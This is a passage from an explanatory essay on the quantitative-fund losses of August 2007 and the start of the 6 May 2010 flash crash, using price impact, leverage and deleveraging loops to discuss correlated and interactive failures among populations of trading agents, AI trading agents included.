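# Similar and Different Trading Algorithms in the Crashes of August 2007 and May 2010, and What They Show About Populations of AI Agents

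## Trading algorithms, prices and two ways a population can fail

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States lost heavily at the same time, with little in the wider markets to explain it. Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy clients. These were quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose their positions, and they traded listed shares. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, date the worst losses to Tuesday 7 to Thursday 9 August. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, rose on the first two of those days and fell nearly 3% on the third. On Friday the share-price movements that had hurt the funds largely reversed, but many funds had already cut their positions and missed part of the recovery. Press reports the following week put losses for the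 month so far at 5% to 30%. Khandani and Lo tentatively attribute the losses to at least one large fund selling off its portfolio quickly, which moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio.

The second crash took about half an hour. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May 2010, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started an automated sale of 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders, market makers, arbitrageurs and longer-term investors bought them. Futures on the S&P 500 fell about 5% and the main fund that tracks the index fell about 6%, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the trade publication FOW. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back near where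 they had started. These figures come from the official report by the staffs of the two US market regulators. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the main academic study of that day and quotes the report at length.

### Order books, price impact and liquidity

An electronic exchange keeps an order book for each thing it trades, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A trader who sends a limit order sets the worst price they will accept. If someone already offers that price or better, the trade happens at once. Otherwise, the order goes into the book. Globex, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange platform where the 2010 futures traded, fills orders with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first.

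Suppose buyers have left orders for 400 contracts at a price of 1,100.00 and for 600 more at 1,099.75. Someone who must sell 1,000 contracts immediately uses up both, and the best remaining bid is 1,099.50. The price has dropped by half a point without any news. Economists call this price impact, and the simplest model of it is a straight line:

ΔP = λ × Q

Here ΔP is the change in price, Q is the net order flow and λ (lambda) is the impact coefficient. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so net order flow counts each trade as a purchase or a sale according to which side initiated it. If impatient buyers take 3,000 contracts from the book while impatient sellers sell 13,000 into it, Q is −10,000. In the example above, 1,000 contracts moved the price by half a point, so λ is 0.0005 points per contract, and net sales of 10,000 lower the price by 5 points, or about 0.45%. If nine-tenths of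 the resting orders are removed, λ rises to 0.005 and the same sales lower the price by 50 points, or about 4.5%. Everyone else who owns the contract takes that loss too, even if they did not trade.

The straight line's coefficient is often called "Kyle's lambda", after a 1985 model by Albert Kyle, who also co-wrote *The Flash Crash*. The line is a simplification, because impact in real data is concave: an order twice as large moves the price by less than twice as much. Khandani and Lo's later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007? Evidence from factors and transactions data*, therefore relates each share's daily return to the logarithm of the dollars traded, with a plus sign on days when the price rose and a minus sign on days when it fell. Their average coefficient was lower in 2007 than a decade earlier, but it jumped in the autumn of 1998, in March 2000, in September 2001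 and in August 2007. The coefficient can vary by trader as well as by date. In their slides presenting *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues estimated the impact of market makers' own impatient orders, in scaled units, at 0.83 on 3 to 5 May 2010 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and 5.99 on 6 May.

A market is liquid when λ is small, so that people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Much of that liquidity comes from market makers, who stand ready both to buy and to sell and earn the small gap between their two prices. A market maker does not want to hold what it buys for long. If sellers keep arriving, its holdings grow, and so does the risk that the price will fall before it can resell, so it buys more only at a discount. In the theoretical work that Kirilenko and colleagues draw on, staying constantly ready to trade also costs money. Market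 makers therefore keep only enough capacity for ordinary imbalances between buying and selling, and a sudden large excess of sell orders pushes the price down until somebody finds the risk of buying worth taking.

Price impact of this kind tends to fade. Buyers demand a discount partly because a seller in a hurry may know something bad. Once they conclude that the seller needed cash or wanted less risk, the price can recover. Both crashes ended in a rebound, which is one reason to read them as failures of liquidity rather than reactions to new facts about companies.

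### Short positions, leverage and index futures

A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one back to return it. The trade makes money if the price has dropped in between. A market-neutral portfolio combines equal dollar amounts of shares bought and shares sold short. With $100 million in each, a 3% rise in the whole market earns $3 million on the shares bought and loses $3 million on the shares sold short. The portfolio's profit depends only on whether the shares bought do better than the shares sold short.

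Those differences are small, and funds magnify them with leverage, the ratio of their positions to their own capital. In Khandani and Lo's example, a broker-dealer supports $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales with $25 million of capital, which is leverage of 8 to 1. A one-day gain of $2 million is then a return of 8%.

If the portfolio instead loses $2 million, the fund's capital drops to $23 million while its positions still total about $200 million, so its leverage rises to 8.7. To get back to 8 to 1, the fund must close about $16 million of positions, half by selling shares it owns and half by buying back shares it has shorted. It may do this by choice, or because its lender makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral that the fund must meet with cash or by closing positions. By the impact formula, closing the portfolio, called an unwind, pushes down the shares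 the fund owned and pushes up the ones it had shorted, so any other fund holding the same portfolio loses on both.

The 2010 crash began in the E-mini, an index future. An index future is a contract that pays in cash according to the level of a share index on a set date. The E-mini is worth $50 times the S&P 500, so at an index level of 1,100 one contract stands for $55,000 of shares. Its smallest price step is a quarter of a point, or $12.50 per contract. An investor who owns many shares and fears a general fall can sell E-minis and keep the shares, and the official report gives this as the purpose of the large sale on 6 May. The E-mini had the highest dollar volume of any US share-index product, and according to earlier research it did the most to set the level of the US market.

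### The main kinds of trading algorithm

The contrarian strategy is the simplest to write down. It buys shares that did worse than average yesterday and shorts those that did better, on the bet that part of the difference will reverse. Khandani and Lo use a version in which each share's weight is

w = −(1/N) × (R − M)

where N is the number of shares, R is the share's return yesterday and M is the average return of all N. Take two shares, one up 3% and the other down 1%. The average is 1%, so the weights are −0.01 and +0.01: short the first, buy the second, in equal amounts. The weights always sum to zero, which makes the portfolio market-neutral by construction. In their data for 1995 the strategy covered 4,781 shares on average, with new positions every day, which nobody could do by hand.

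This strategy is also a slow form of market making. A share that lagged yesterday probably had more sellers than buyers, and the contrarian fund buys it. In calm times that steadies prices and earns a return. If the selling goes on for days because someone is liquidating a large portfolio, the fund keeps buying as the price falls and loses money.

Factor strategies rank shares by a characteristic that has been associated with higher returns in the past. A value strategy buys shares that look cheap relative to the company's accounts (for instance, those with a high ratio of book value to share price) and shorts those that look expensive. A momentum strategy buys recent winners, so it may buy shares that a contrarian fund is selling. Because researchers find these patterns in the same historical records, and many funds build portfolios with the same commercial risk software, separate firms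 can end up with very similar holdings without any contact between them.

An execution algorithm takes a large order that someone has already decided on and feeds it to the market in pieces. The one used on 6 May was a volume-participation algorithm. It aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If that volume doubled from 50,000 contracts to 100,000, its target doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers, but as Kirilenko and colleagues point out in their slides, "Volume is really not the same as liquidity". On 6 May, 5.1 million contracts traded, compared with a daily average of 2.4 million over the previous three days, while resting orders to buy nearly disappeared.

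High-frequency traders buy and sell very often, keep small positions and hold them briefly. Some of their trading resembles market making, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that the two groups' holdings changed differently with the price. Market makers' holdings tended to rise in the same second as the price fell, as expected of traders who absorb other people's sales. High-frequency traders' holdings moved in the same direction as the price for the first few seconds. On 3 to 5 May, about half of high-frequency traders' volume came from orders that took liquidity from the book, compared with 35% for market makers.

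Arbitrage algorithms trade on price gaps between markets. If E-minis are slightly cheap relative to SPY, the exchange-traded fund that holds the same 500 shares, the algorithms buy E-minis and sell SPY or the shares themselves until the gap closes. This keeps prices consistent, but it also carries a fall from one market into another, as it did on 6 May.

### Populations of agents and how they fail

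An agent here is anything that decides and acts in a market: a person, a fund, an algorithm, or an AI trading agent, which is a program in which a large language model decides what to buy or sell. A homogeneous population consists of agents that follow the same or closely similar decision rules, or that hold closely similar positions. Agents with different rules can hold similar positions. For example, a human stock-picker who prefers cheap companies may own many of the same stocks as a value algorithm, and if the algorithm's owner unwinds its positions, both will lose money. The quantitative funds of August 2007 were a homogeneous population in this sense, though the wider stock market was not.

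In a heterogeneous population, agents follow different rules. The E-mini market on 6 May 2010 is an unusually well-documented example because Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every trade and sorted all 15,422 accounts by behaviour.

| Type of account | How an account qualifies | Accounts | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active of the accounts that buy and sell all day and keep small positions | 16 | 28.57% |
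| Market makers | The other accounts of that kind | 179 | 9.00% |
| Fundamental buyers | End the day with net purchases of at least 15% of their own volume | 1,263 | 12.01% |
| Fundamental sellers | End the day with net sales of at least 15% of their own volume | 1,276 | 10.04% |
| Opportunistic traders | All the rest, among them arbitrageurs | 5,808 | 40.13% |
| Small traders | Trade fewer than 10 contracts | 6,880 | 0.25% |

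Similarity is a matter of degree and depends on which traders are compared. The 16 high-frequency accounts closely resemble one another, so a diverse market can contain a group of similar traders.

The other two terms describe how harm comes about. In a correlated failure, many agents err or act in the same direction at once because they are alike or receive the same input. In an interactive failure, agents cause harm by responding to one another's actions, though each may behave acceptably alone. For example, an execution program that sells a fixed share of volume and a market maker with a strict limit on its holdings are both ordinary on a normal day.

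In many cases, correlated failure occurs in populations that are alike and interactive failure in populations that are mixed, but the definitions don't require this. A thousand small savers who buy the same bad share on the advice of the same faulty program will lose together when the company goes bankrupt. That is correlated failure in a homogeneous population, and no saver's action affected any other's. Correlated failure can also occur in a heterogeneous population. A market maker, a momentum fund and an execution program with nothing in common except a price feed can fail together if the feed shows a false price and all three act on it.

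Identical agents can also fail through interaction. Suppose a hundred leveraged funds hold the same portfolio and follow the same rule of cutting positions after a 5% loss, and one of them sells for its own reasons. If that fund is large enough, its sales push some of the others past a 5% loss, their sales push more funds past it, and most of the damage comes from the funds' responses to each other. In Khandani and Lo's account, August 2007 was much like this, because the overlap between portfolios determined which funds lost money and the price impact of each fund's selling spread the losses to the others.

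## August 2007: how similar portfolios lost money together

In the second week of August 2007, Renaissance Technologies told its investors that one of its main funds had lost 8.7% since the start of the month, leaving it down 7.4% for the year. Highbridge Capital's Statistical Opportunities Fund had lost 18% by the 8th. Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20%, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a single week. Khandani and Lo took these figures from the *Wall Street Journal*. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, nobody should expect even one such move in the history of the universe, so several in a week suggest that the funds had badly underestimated how far prices could move against them.

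### A simulated strategy in place of fund records

Hedge funds keep their positions secret, and so do their prime brokers, the banks that lend to them and hold their collateral. The economists Khandani and Lo therefore used public share prices to simulate a simple strategy of the kind such funds follow, and checked whether it would have lost money when the real funds did.

"What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" simulates a contrarian strategy that buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. Each share's weight is w = −(1/N) × (R − M), where N is the number of shares, R is the share's return the day before, and M is the average return of all N shares that day. The strategy loses money when a large fund spends several days selling the same shares, so a run of losses is a sign that somebody may be liquidating.

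The weights sum to zero, so there is no net investment to divide the profit by. Khandani and Lo divide it by I, the number of dollars held on each side:

I = ½ × Σ|w|

return = Σ(w × R′) / I

where R′ is each share's return today. In the earlier example of two shares, one up 3% yesterday and the other down 1%, the weights were −0.01 and +0.01, so I is 0.01. If the first share falls 1% today and the second rises 1%, the profit is 0.0002 and the return is 2%. If the first rises 1% and the second falls 1%, the return is −2%. This calculation assumes one dollar of capital for every dollar of shares bought and dollar of shares shorted, the minimum that US rules required of ordinary investors, and it counts as leverage of 2 to 1. A fund with leverage of 8 to 1 holds four times as much per dollar of capital, so its returns are four times as large in both directions.

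The 2007 simulation covered about 3,700 US shares priced between $5 and $2,000. The table shows its results for the week. Khandani and Lo give the returns for Tuesday to Friday and for the whole week, so Monday's figure is the week's return minus the returns for the other four days.

| Day | Return at 2 to 1 | Return at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
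| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Sum for the week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

The simulated strategy lost money on the same three days as the real funds. In 2006 its daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52%, or about 0.9% over three days if the days are independent, so the three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 standard deviations. Friday's gain was 11.4 daily standard deviations. Over the whole week, though, the unleveraged return was unremarkable, so someone who checked the strategy only on Fridays would have missed the losses.

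Leverage made it much harder to wait for Friday's rebound. A fund that starts Tuesday with $25 million of capital and earns the returns in the right-hand column has $18.7 million by Thursday's close. If it keeps its leverage at 8 to 1 overnight, the rebound brings it back to about $23.2 million. If it halves its leverage on Thursday evening, it finishes Friday with about $20.9 million. Many real funds cut their positions while they were losing money, which is why their losses for the month were much worse than the simulated loss for the week.

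The figure of 8 to 1 is an estimate, because Khandani and Lo had no records of the leverage funds actually used. The contrarian strategy had become steadily less profitable as more money followed it. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. Khandani and Lo calculated that a manager would have needed leverage of 7.76 to 1 in 2006 and 8.96 to 1 in 2007 to match the 1998 return. In their 2008 follow-up, they describe ratios between 4 to 1 and 10 to 1 as quite common among funds of this type.

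### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo's explanation, the unwind hypothesis, begins with losses in credit markets. Two Bear Stearns credit funds had collapsed in June. Sowood Capital had lost more than half its value in July and sold its portfolio to Citadel. Countrywide, the largest US home lender, was in growing trouble. Managers usually need several business days after the end of a month to value their positions, so many may have first seen July's credit losses in full between 7 and 9 August. A manager who holds both mortgage securities and shares, and who needs cash or wants less risk, will probably sell the shares first because they are easier to sell.

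On this account, at least one large market-neutral portfolio was liquidated quickly, which pushed down the shares it owned and pushed up the shares it had shorted. Suppose it owned shares that were cheap relative to earnings and had shorted shares with low dividends. Cheap shares would then fall and low-dividend shares would rise, and every other fund that had made the same two bets would lose on both, whatever its reasons for making them.

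Khandani and Lo infer that the seller was market-neutral because the S&P 500 and the main index of shares outside the United States both rose on Tuesday and Wednesday. A large fund that only owned shares would have pushed prices in general down by selling them. They also found nothing unusual in bonds, currencies, commodities or volatility on those two days. Because both indexes rose, a trading halt tied to a fall in either index would not have triggered on either day.

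The losses also varied with the size of the companies. Khandani and Lo sorted shares into ten groups by market value and ran the strategy within each. Over the three days it lost 8.09%, 9.33% and 8.95% in the third, fourth and fifth smallest groups and 8.81% in the eighth, against 6.85% for all shares. Contrarian funds should have had most of their money in the middle groups, because shares in the smallest companies are too hard to trade in bulk and shares in the largest yield too little profit.

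By Wednesday evening many funds had lost more than they or their lenders allowed. Most probably cut their positions before Thursday's opening, either by choice or because a prime broker insisted, and Khandani and Lo call this "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Each fund was trying to reduce its own risk, but together their trades produced Thursday's 11.43% loss in the leveraged simulation. The S&P 500 also fell 2.95% that day. Khandani and Lo suspect that funds with mostly long positions had begun to sell, but they also mention that the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three mortgage funds that day and that central banks injected cash into money markets.

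Friday's rebound has two possible causes, which may have acted together. The selling may have finished, leaving the contrarian strategy with unusually large price gaps to bet on. New investors with cash may also have recognised that prices had moved for no good reason. Khandani and Lo expected the rebound to be partial in either case, because the funds that would normally have closed the gaps had less capital on Friday than on Monday.

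### The deleveraging loop in numbers

Figures make it easier to judge how the first fund's sale could lead to everyone else's losses. This example uses the familiar fund balance sheet of $25 million of capital, $100 million of shares bought and $100 million of shares sold short. The price impact and the number of funds are invented.

Suppose λ is 0.00625% per $1 million, for purchases as well as sales. An outside fund with the same holdings closes $160 million of long positions and $160 million of short positions. The shares all the funds own fall 1%, and those they have shorted rise 1%. Each remaining fund loses $1 million on each side, or $2 million in all. As in the earlier example, it must then close about $16 million of positions, half on each side, to return to 8 to 1.

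If there are ten such funds, together they sell $80 million and buy back $80 million. Prices move another 0.5% on each side, which costs each fund another $1 million, so each must close another $8 million of its positions, and so on. If there are twenty, the first round of cuts moves prices by 1%, and each fund loses $2 million again.

| Loss per fund, $ million | Ten funds | Twenty funds |
|---|---|---|
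| From the outside sale | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| From the first round of cuts | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| From the second round | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| From the third round | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Total if the rounds continue | 4.00 | no limit |

Call k the ratio of each round's loss to the one before:

k = N × (L/2) × λ × G

N is the number of funds, L is their leverage ratio and G is the total size of each fund's positions, long plus short, in millions of dollars. With ten funds, k = 10 × 4 × 0.0000625 × 200 = 0.5. The total loss is the first loss divided by (1 − k), which is twice the first loss. With twenty funds, k reaches 1 and the losses grow without limit.

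G is the leverage ratio multiplied by capital, so k grows with the square of leverage. At 4 to 1, the same twenty funds with the same capital have a k of 0.25, and their cuts add only a third to their initial losses. This may be the formula's most useful result, because going from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1 quadruples k, while a manager would naturally expect it only to double the risk.

The table treats each fund's positions as fixed at $200 million, but they shrink with every round, so later price moves cause smaller losses. With that correction, ten funds lose about $3.6 million each before the loop ends, and twenty lose about $9.3 million each, more than a third of their capital. The table also assumes that nobody else steps in to buy, and that price impact grows linearly and never fades. In August 2007, impact probably wasn't linear, and somebody eventually did buy. The main result still holds.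 Whether a loss stays small depends on how many other funds hold the same positions, and none of the funds could observe that number.

### Fire sales and overlapping portfolios in economic theory

The wider credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 led to several analyses of how one fire sale, a forced sale at a depressed price, leads to another. Khandani and Lo's 2008 paper summarises three that bear on the loop. Markus Brunnermeier observed that expected mortgage losses were modest, about as much as investors lose when the US stock market drops by 2% or 3%, so something must have amplified them. In his liquidity spiral, falling prices weaken borrowers' balance sheets and force them to sell. Prices then fall further and become more volatile, so lenders demand more collateral for the same position, which forces more sales.

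The illustration above leaves out that second part by keeping the permitted leverage at 8 to 1. Suppose instead that the prime broker lowers the limit to 6 to 1 after the first $2 million loss. With $23 million of capital, the fund may then hold only $138 million of positions, so it must close $62 million instead of $16 million. Adrian and Shin provide some evidence that leverage moves in this direction. US investment banks raised their leverage when their balance sheets grew and lowered it when they shrank. Allen and Carletti study prices at the end of such a process, when buyers have limited cash and assets trade well below what their expected income would justify.

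Those three analyses concern credit markets and banks. For overlapping share portfolios, Khandani and Lo offer a thought experiment. Several large hedge funds buy US shares whose identification numbers are odd and short those whose numbers are even. One fund then has to liquidate, and all the others lose money in proportion to the size and speed of the sale. A fund that owns only shares with prime numbers may lose as well. The strategy is nonsense, but an excellent one would lose money in the same way, so a sudden loss across many funds is weak evidence about whether their models were any good.

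The 2008 paper also contains a small mathematical model of why market-making strategies lose during a liquidation. Khandani and Lo split each share's return into temporary price pushes from impatient buyers and sellers, which fade, and a common factor that affects many shares at once, which may trend. A contrarian trader who holds positions for q periods then has an expected profit, measured in units of the variance of the temporary part, of roughly

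(1 − d^q)/2 − [ρ(1 − ρ^q)/(1 − ρ)] × V × B

Here d is the fraction of a temporary push that remains after one period, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly the common factor trends. V is the variance of the common factor relative to that of the temporary pushes, and B measures how differently individual shares respond to the factor. The first term is the profit from waiting for prices to recover, and it is always positive. The second is the loss from trading against a trend.

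Khandani and Lo plot this for d = ½, V = 50 and B = 1/16, values they admit are arbitrary. With no trend (ρ = 0), a trader who holds for one period earns 0.25. With a mild trend (ρ = 0.1), the same trader loses about 0.06, while one who holds for five periods earns about 0.14. A trader who is more patient, or has a more patient lender, therefore profits from the same purchases on which the other loses. Real prices that week followed a similar pattern. Khandani and Lo built a contrarian portfolio from each day's returns and held it for one to five days. The one based on Tuesday's returns lost 2.88% after one day and 4.49% after two, but by the fifth day it was 4.52% ahead.

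### The unwind by the clock

For the follow-up, Khandani and Lo used about 805 million trades from July to September 2007 in shares of the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. They divided each day into five-minute intervals and simulated two kinds of portfolio.

The first kind followed five well-known factors. Three measured how cheap a company's shares were by comparing its book value, earnings or cash flow with its share price. The other two were momentum in share prices and momentum in earnings. For each factor, the simulated fund bought the tenth of shares that ranked highest and shorted the tenth that ranked lowest. The three cheapness portfolios began to decline at the start of July, while the two momentum portfolios rose. An ordinary change in investors' preferences could have caused this, so Khandani and Lo also looked at trading volume. If funds were closing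 factor portfolios, shares with extreme rankings should have traded unusually heavily. For each day, they calculated the percentage of the variation in trading activity across shares that the rankings explained. It never exceeded 5% before July but passed 10% in early August.

The second kind of portfolio imitated a market maker. Every five minutes it bought the worst-performing tenth of shares from the previous five minutes and shorted the best-performing tenth, and it closed all its positions by the end of the day. It made money every day in the last week of July. Khandani and Lo used its losses in August, together with the movements of the factor portfolios, to work out when the selling happened.

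They place a first, brief unwind on Wednesday 1 August, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. Portfolios that bought shares with high book value or high earnings relative to price dropped abruptly, while the other three factor portfolios gained a little. This is roughly what would happen if somebody was selling the first two and closing bets against the other three. A longer unwind began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about 1 p.m. It seems to have been strongest among financial companies, in portfolios based on book value and earnings momentum. The imitation market maker lost money across all shares taken together for the first time in the data.

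The losses were small at first, averaging 1.30 hundredths of a percent per five-minute interval on Monday and 1.12 on Tuesday. On Wednesday the average loss jumped to 18.69, which over the 76 intervals in the simulated day adds up to roughly 14% before leverage. Every group of shares lost money that day, whether Khandani and Lo sorted them by size, factor or industry. The average loss was 9.82 on Thursday, 4.38 on Friday and 4.90 the following Monday, and the average return turned positive again on Tuesday 14 August.

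Khandani and Lo explain Wednesday's jump by a withdrawal of market makers. Official market makers on exchanges had a duty to keep trading, but by 2007 hedge funds with high-frequency strategies were doing much of the same work without that duty. Khandani and Lo suggest that after two days of losses, these funds realised far more selling was coming than they could absorb, and that some of them stopped or cut back on Wednesday. The same amount of selling then moved prices further. A trader who kept buying and could wait would have done very well. The simulated daily portfolios based on Wednesday's and Thursday's returns were up 8.20% and 8.96% after five days, without leverage.

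Khandani and Lo's conjecture that some market makers withdrew on Wednesday 8 August is reasonable, but it is less secure than their account of when the sales happened. A market maker can lose money because selling gets heavier or because fewer rivals are there to absorb it, and prices alone are not enough to distinguish the two. In support of a withdrawal, they found that the link between factor rankings and trading volume was high all week, so for most factors the selling does not seem to have become much heavier on Wednesday, although it did for price momentum. They also found that price impact rose, but the extra rise came on Friday 10 August, two days after the supposed withdrawal, and impact had been well above its early-July level since 26 July. By their estimate, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade on 2 July. The gap is so large partly because they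 relate returns to the logarithm of trade size, so a 50% rise in the coefficient becomes a very large difference in dollars.

The first paper dates the start of the losses to Tuesday 7 August, and the second to Monday the 6th, with an earlier episode on the 1st. The dates differ because the strategies work on different timescales. The daily contrarian strategy trades on yesterday's returns, so it cannot lose from a trend until the trend has lasted into a second day. If heavy selling begins on Monday morning and continues, the portfolio built from Monday's returns loses money on Tuesday. The five-minute version can lose from a trend within ten minutes. In the second paper's own daily simulation, the portfolio built from Monday's returns lost 1.47% on Tuesday, so the two sets of results agree. Khandani and Lo had also guessed in 2007 that some selling began earlier, since the contrarian strategy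 dipped a little in late July while trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was unusually high.

### How far to trust the account

Khandani and Lo describe their 2007 paper as closer to an evolving case study than to formal research, and they ask readers to be sceptical. Both papers rely entirely on simulated portfolios and public prices, with no direct evidence from any fund's trading records, and neither identifies the first seller.

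The rebound is the strongest evidence that a forced sale caused the losses. By Monday 13 August, all five factor portfolios were within 2% of their value on the previous Wednesday morning. Prices should have stayed at Thursday's levels if the patterns these funds traded on had stopped working, or if investors had learned something bad about the companies. Other researchers reached similar conclusions at the time. A study by Goldman Sachs Asset Management, whose own funds had lost money, found signs of the same unwind in Japan, Britain and continental Europe.

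The overlap between portfolios is harder to demonstrate. In the 2007 paper, Khandani and Lo infer it largely from the fact that the funds lost money together, which they then explain by the overlap. They also give independent reasons to expect it. Separate firms used some of the same historical data and risk software. 130/30 funds, which buy $130 of shares and short $30 for every $100 invested, relied on much the same signals and had grown to about $75 billion. The trading-volume evidence in the 2008 paper is more useful because it does not depend on the losses. It suggests that investors were trading shares with extreme factor rankings unusually heavily during those weeks.

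Khandani and Lo think the first seller was probably a fund or bank trading desk that held both credit securities and shares and had lost money on the credit side. They also describe an alternative in which several quantitative managers saw the trouble in credit markets and each sensibly decided to borrow less. They say outsiders cannot tell which happened. The difference matters because, in the alternative, a few cautious managers who did not know how many others held the same shares would have been enough to set off the losses, even if no fund was under pressure.

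By 2008, Khandani and Lo believed that even the people directly involved might not have understood the wider situation. They withdrew their 2007 remark that some industry professionals already knew what had happened. Their later view seems plausible, because a fund manager could see their own losses and perhaps hear rumours about a rival, but could not add up everyone's positions.

Risk models made the problem worse because they use past changes in a portfolio's value to estimate how much it might lose. Contrarian trading steadies prices in normal times, so those changes are small and seem to justify more leverage, but the estimates leave out the risk of a mass liquidation that has not happened before. Khandani and Lo add that no manager could fix this alone. If all funds agreed to borrow less, each would have an incentive to break the agreement to earn higher returns.

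### Why August 1998 was different

The best comparison is with August 1998. On 17 August that year Russia defaulted on some of its government bonds, and investors moved into safer assets. Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund that traded mostly on small price differences between bonds, lost $550 million in one day that week, and a group of banks rescued it in September. Funds that had made similar bets received margin calls, sold, pushed prices further against themselves and received more margin calls. This closely resembles the mechanism in the unwind hypothesis. But when Khandani and Lo simulated the contrarian strategy on share prices for August and September 1998, they found no discernible effect on its performance.

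Khandani and Lo suggest three explanations for the contrast between 1998 and 2007, all of which they think may be partly right. In 1998 fewer firms held both bond and share strategies, so losses on bonds gave fewer firms a reason to sell shares. These share strategies also held less money: the average fund in the database they used managed $62 million at the start of 1994 and $229 million by July 2007. And funds probably borrowed less. In the loop formula, raising leverage from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1 with capital unchanged makes k sixteen times as large, so leverage alone could account for a big part of the contrast. However, Khandani and Lo chose 2 to 1 as a baseline for 1998 and did not measure the leverage funds were using.

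Shares also became more expensive to trade in 1998. The follow-up paper's measure of price impact began to rise that August and peaked in October. But the contrarian strategy showed no sign of a large fund quickly liquidating a market-neutral portfolio. If Khandani and Lo are right about why 2007 was different, the industry's growth between the two years created a link between mortgage losses and share prices that had been absent or too weak to notice in 1998.

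### Later crowded unwinds

Quantitative funds have lost money together several times since, most clearly in the summer of 2025. Goldman Sachs's prime brokerage business estimated that they lost 4.2% between June and late July, while US shares rose by about 8% and funds run by human stock-pickers had no similar losses. The funds lost a little on most days for nearly two months, with no single day like 8 August 2007.

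MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) is the most detailed attempt at an explanation. MSCI, which sells indexes and risk models to investors, found that heavily shorted shares rose while shares in profitable companies and recent winners lagged, the opposite of what most quantitative funds bet on. Shares that were both heavily shorted and unusually volatile rose by more than a standard risk model predicted from the two characteristics separately. MSCI also looked for crowding, which occurs when many funds trade the same group of shares. Crowded shares tend to move together even after allowing for the general market, and this correlation dropped during the summer for shares at the extremes of several factors. MSCI interprets the drop as a sign that funds were closing shared positions.

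MSCI had no more access to fund holdings than Khandani and Lo did, and it sells the crowding measure it used. The measure also averages over the previous 63 trading days, while the episode lasted only 38, so part of the drop could come from older days leaving the average. Still, MSCI's interpretation agrees with what the funds' brokers saw. Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs note, apparently from July, in which the bank linked the losses to funds trying to leave crowded trades, especially short positions. According to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025), Morgan Stanley estimated that funds recovered about 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month.

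The next episode, in October 2025, was faster. Goldman Sachs estimated that quantitative funds were down about 1.8% so far that month, after one of their worst four-day runs in almost two years. According to Reuters' *Systematic hedge funds hit with daily losses in October, says Goldman Sachs* (2025), funds trying to limit their losses had all tried to leave the same positions at once. Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds*, which relays a Bloomberg story, reports that a Renaissance fund was down about 15% by 10 October, while ordinary stock-picking funds were roughly flat.

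In the summer of 2026, quantitative funds again lost money together in crowded trades. According to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Mackenzie and Cooper in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, the funds had gained 14.4% for the year by 22 June but only 10.8% by early July. They had lost a quarter of the year's gains in about two weeks.

Nearly all of these figures come from the prime brokerage arms of two banks, which can see their own clients' positions but publish only averages and brief explanations. That is better information than Khandani and Lo had in 2007, but outsiders cannot check it. The losses are much smaller than those of August 2007. Lower leverage could be one reason, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

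Funds can crowd into the same shares without using algorithms. Later in July 2026, investors in Asia rushed to sell shares linked to artificial intelligence, which had been one of the year's most profitable bets. By July 28, Asian funds whose managers pick shares by studying companies were down 18.6% for the month on average, according to a Goldman Sachs note described in Hedgeweek's *Asia long-short hedge funds on course for worst monthly losses, says Goldman*. That is several times the average loss of the quantitative funds in any of the episodes of 2025 and 2026.

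## 6 May 2010: how different algorithms drove prices down

Staff from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises shares, investigated the crash together for nearly five months. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), is the main record of the afternoon. The staff could see which accounts had traded futures, but nobody outside the hedge funds could see this kind of detail for August 2007.

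For the futures market, the staffs relied partly on an early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, all four of whom had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The two works agree about futures partly because they share this analysis, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Other researchers have since disputed how much of the crash the large sale caused.

### A nervous market and a large sale

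Share prices had been falling since the morning. According to Schapiro (2010), the SEC chair's testimony to the Senate two weeks later, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down 161 points, or about 1.5%, by 2:00 p.m. Investors were worried about Greece's finances, the British election and a forthcoming US jobs report. By 2:30 the Dow was down about 2.5%, and resting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion, according to calculations by CFTC and SEC staff. The sale that began at 2:32 was worth $4.1 billion, so the existing bids covered less than two-thirds of it and the seller needed new bids to complete it.

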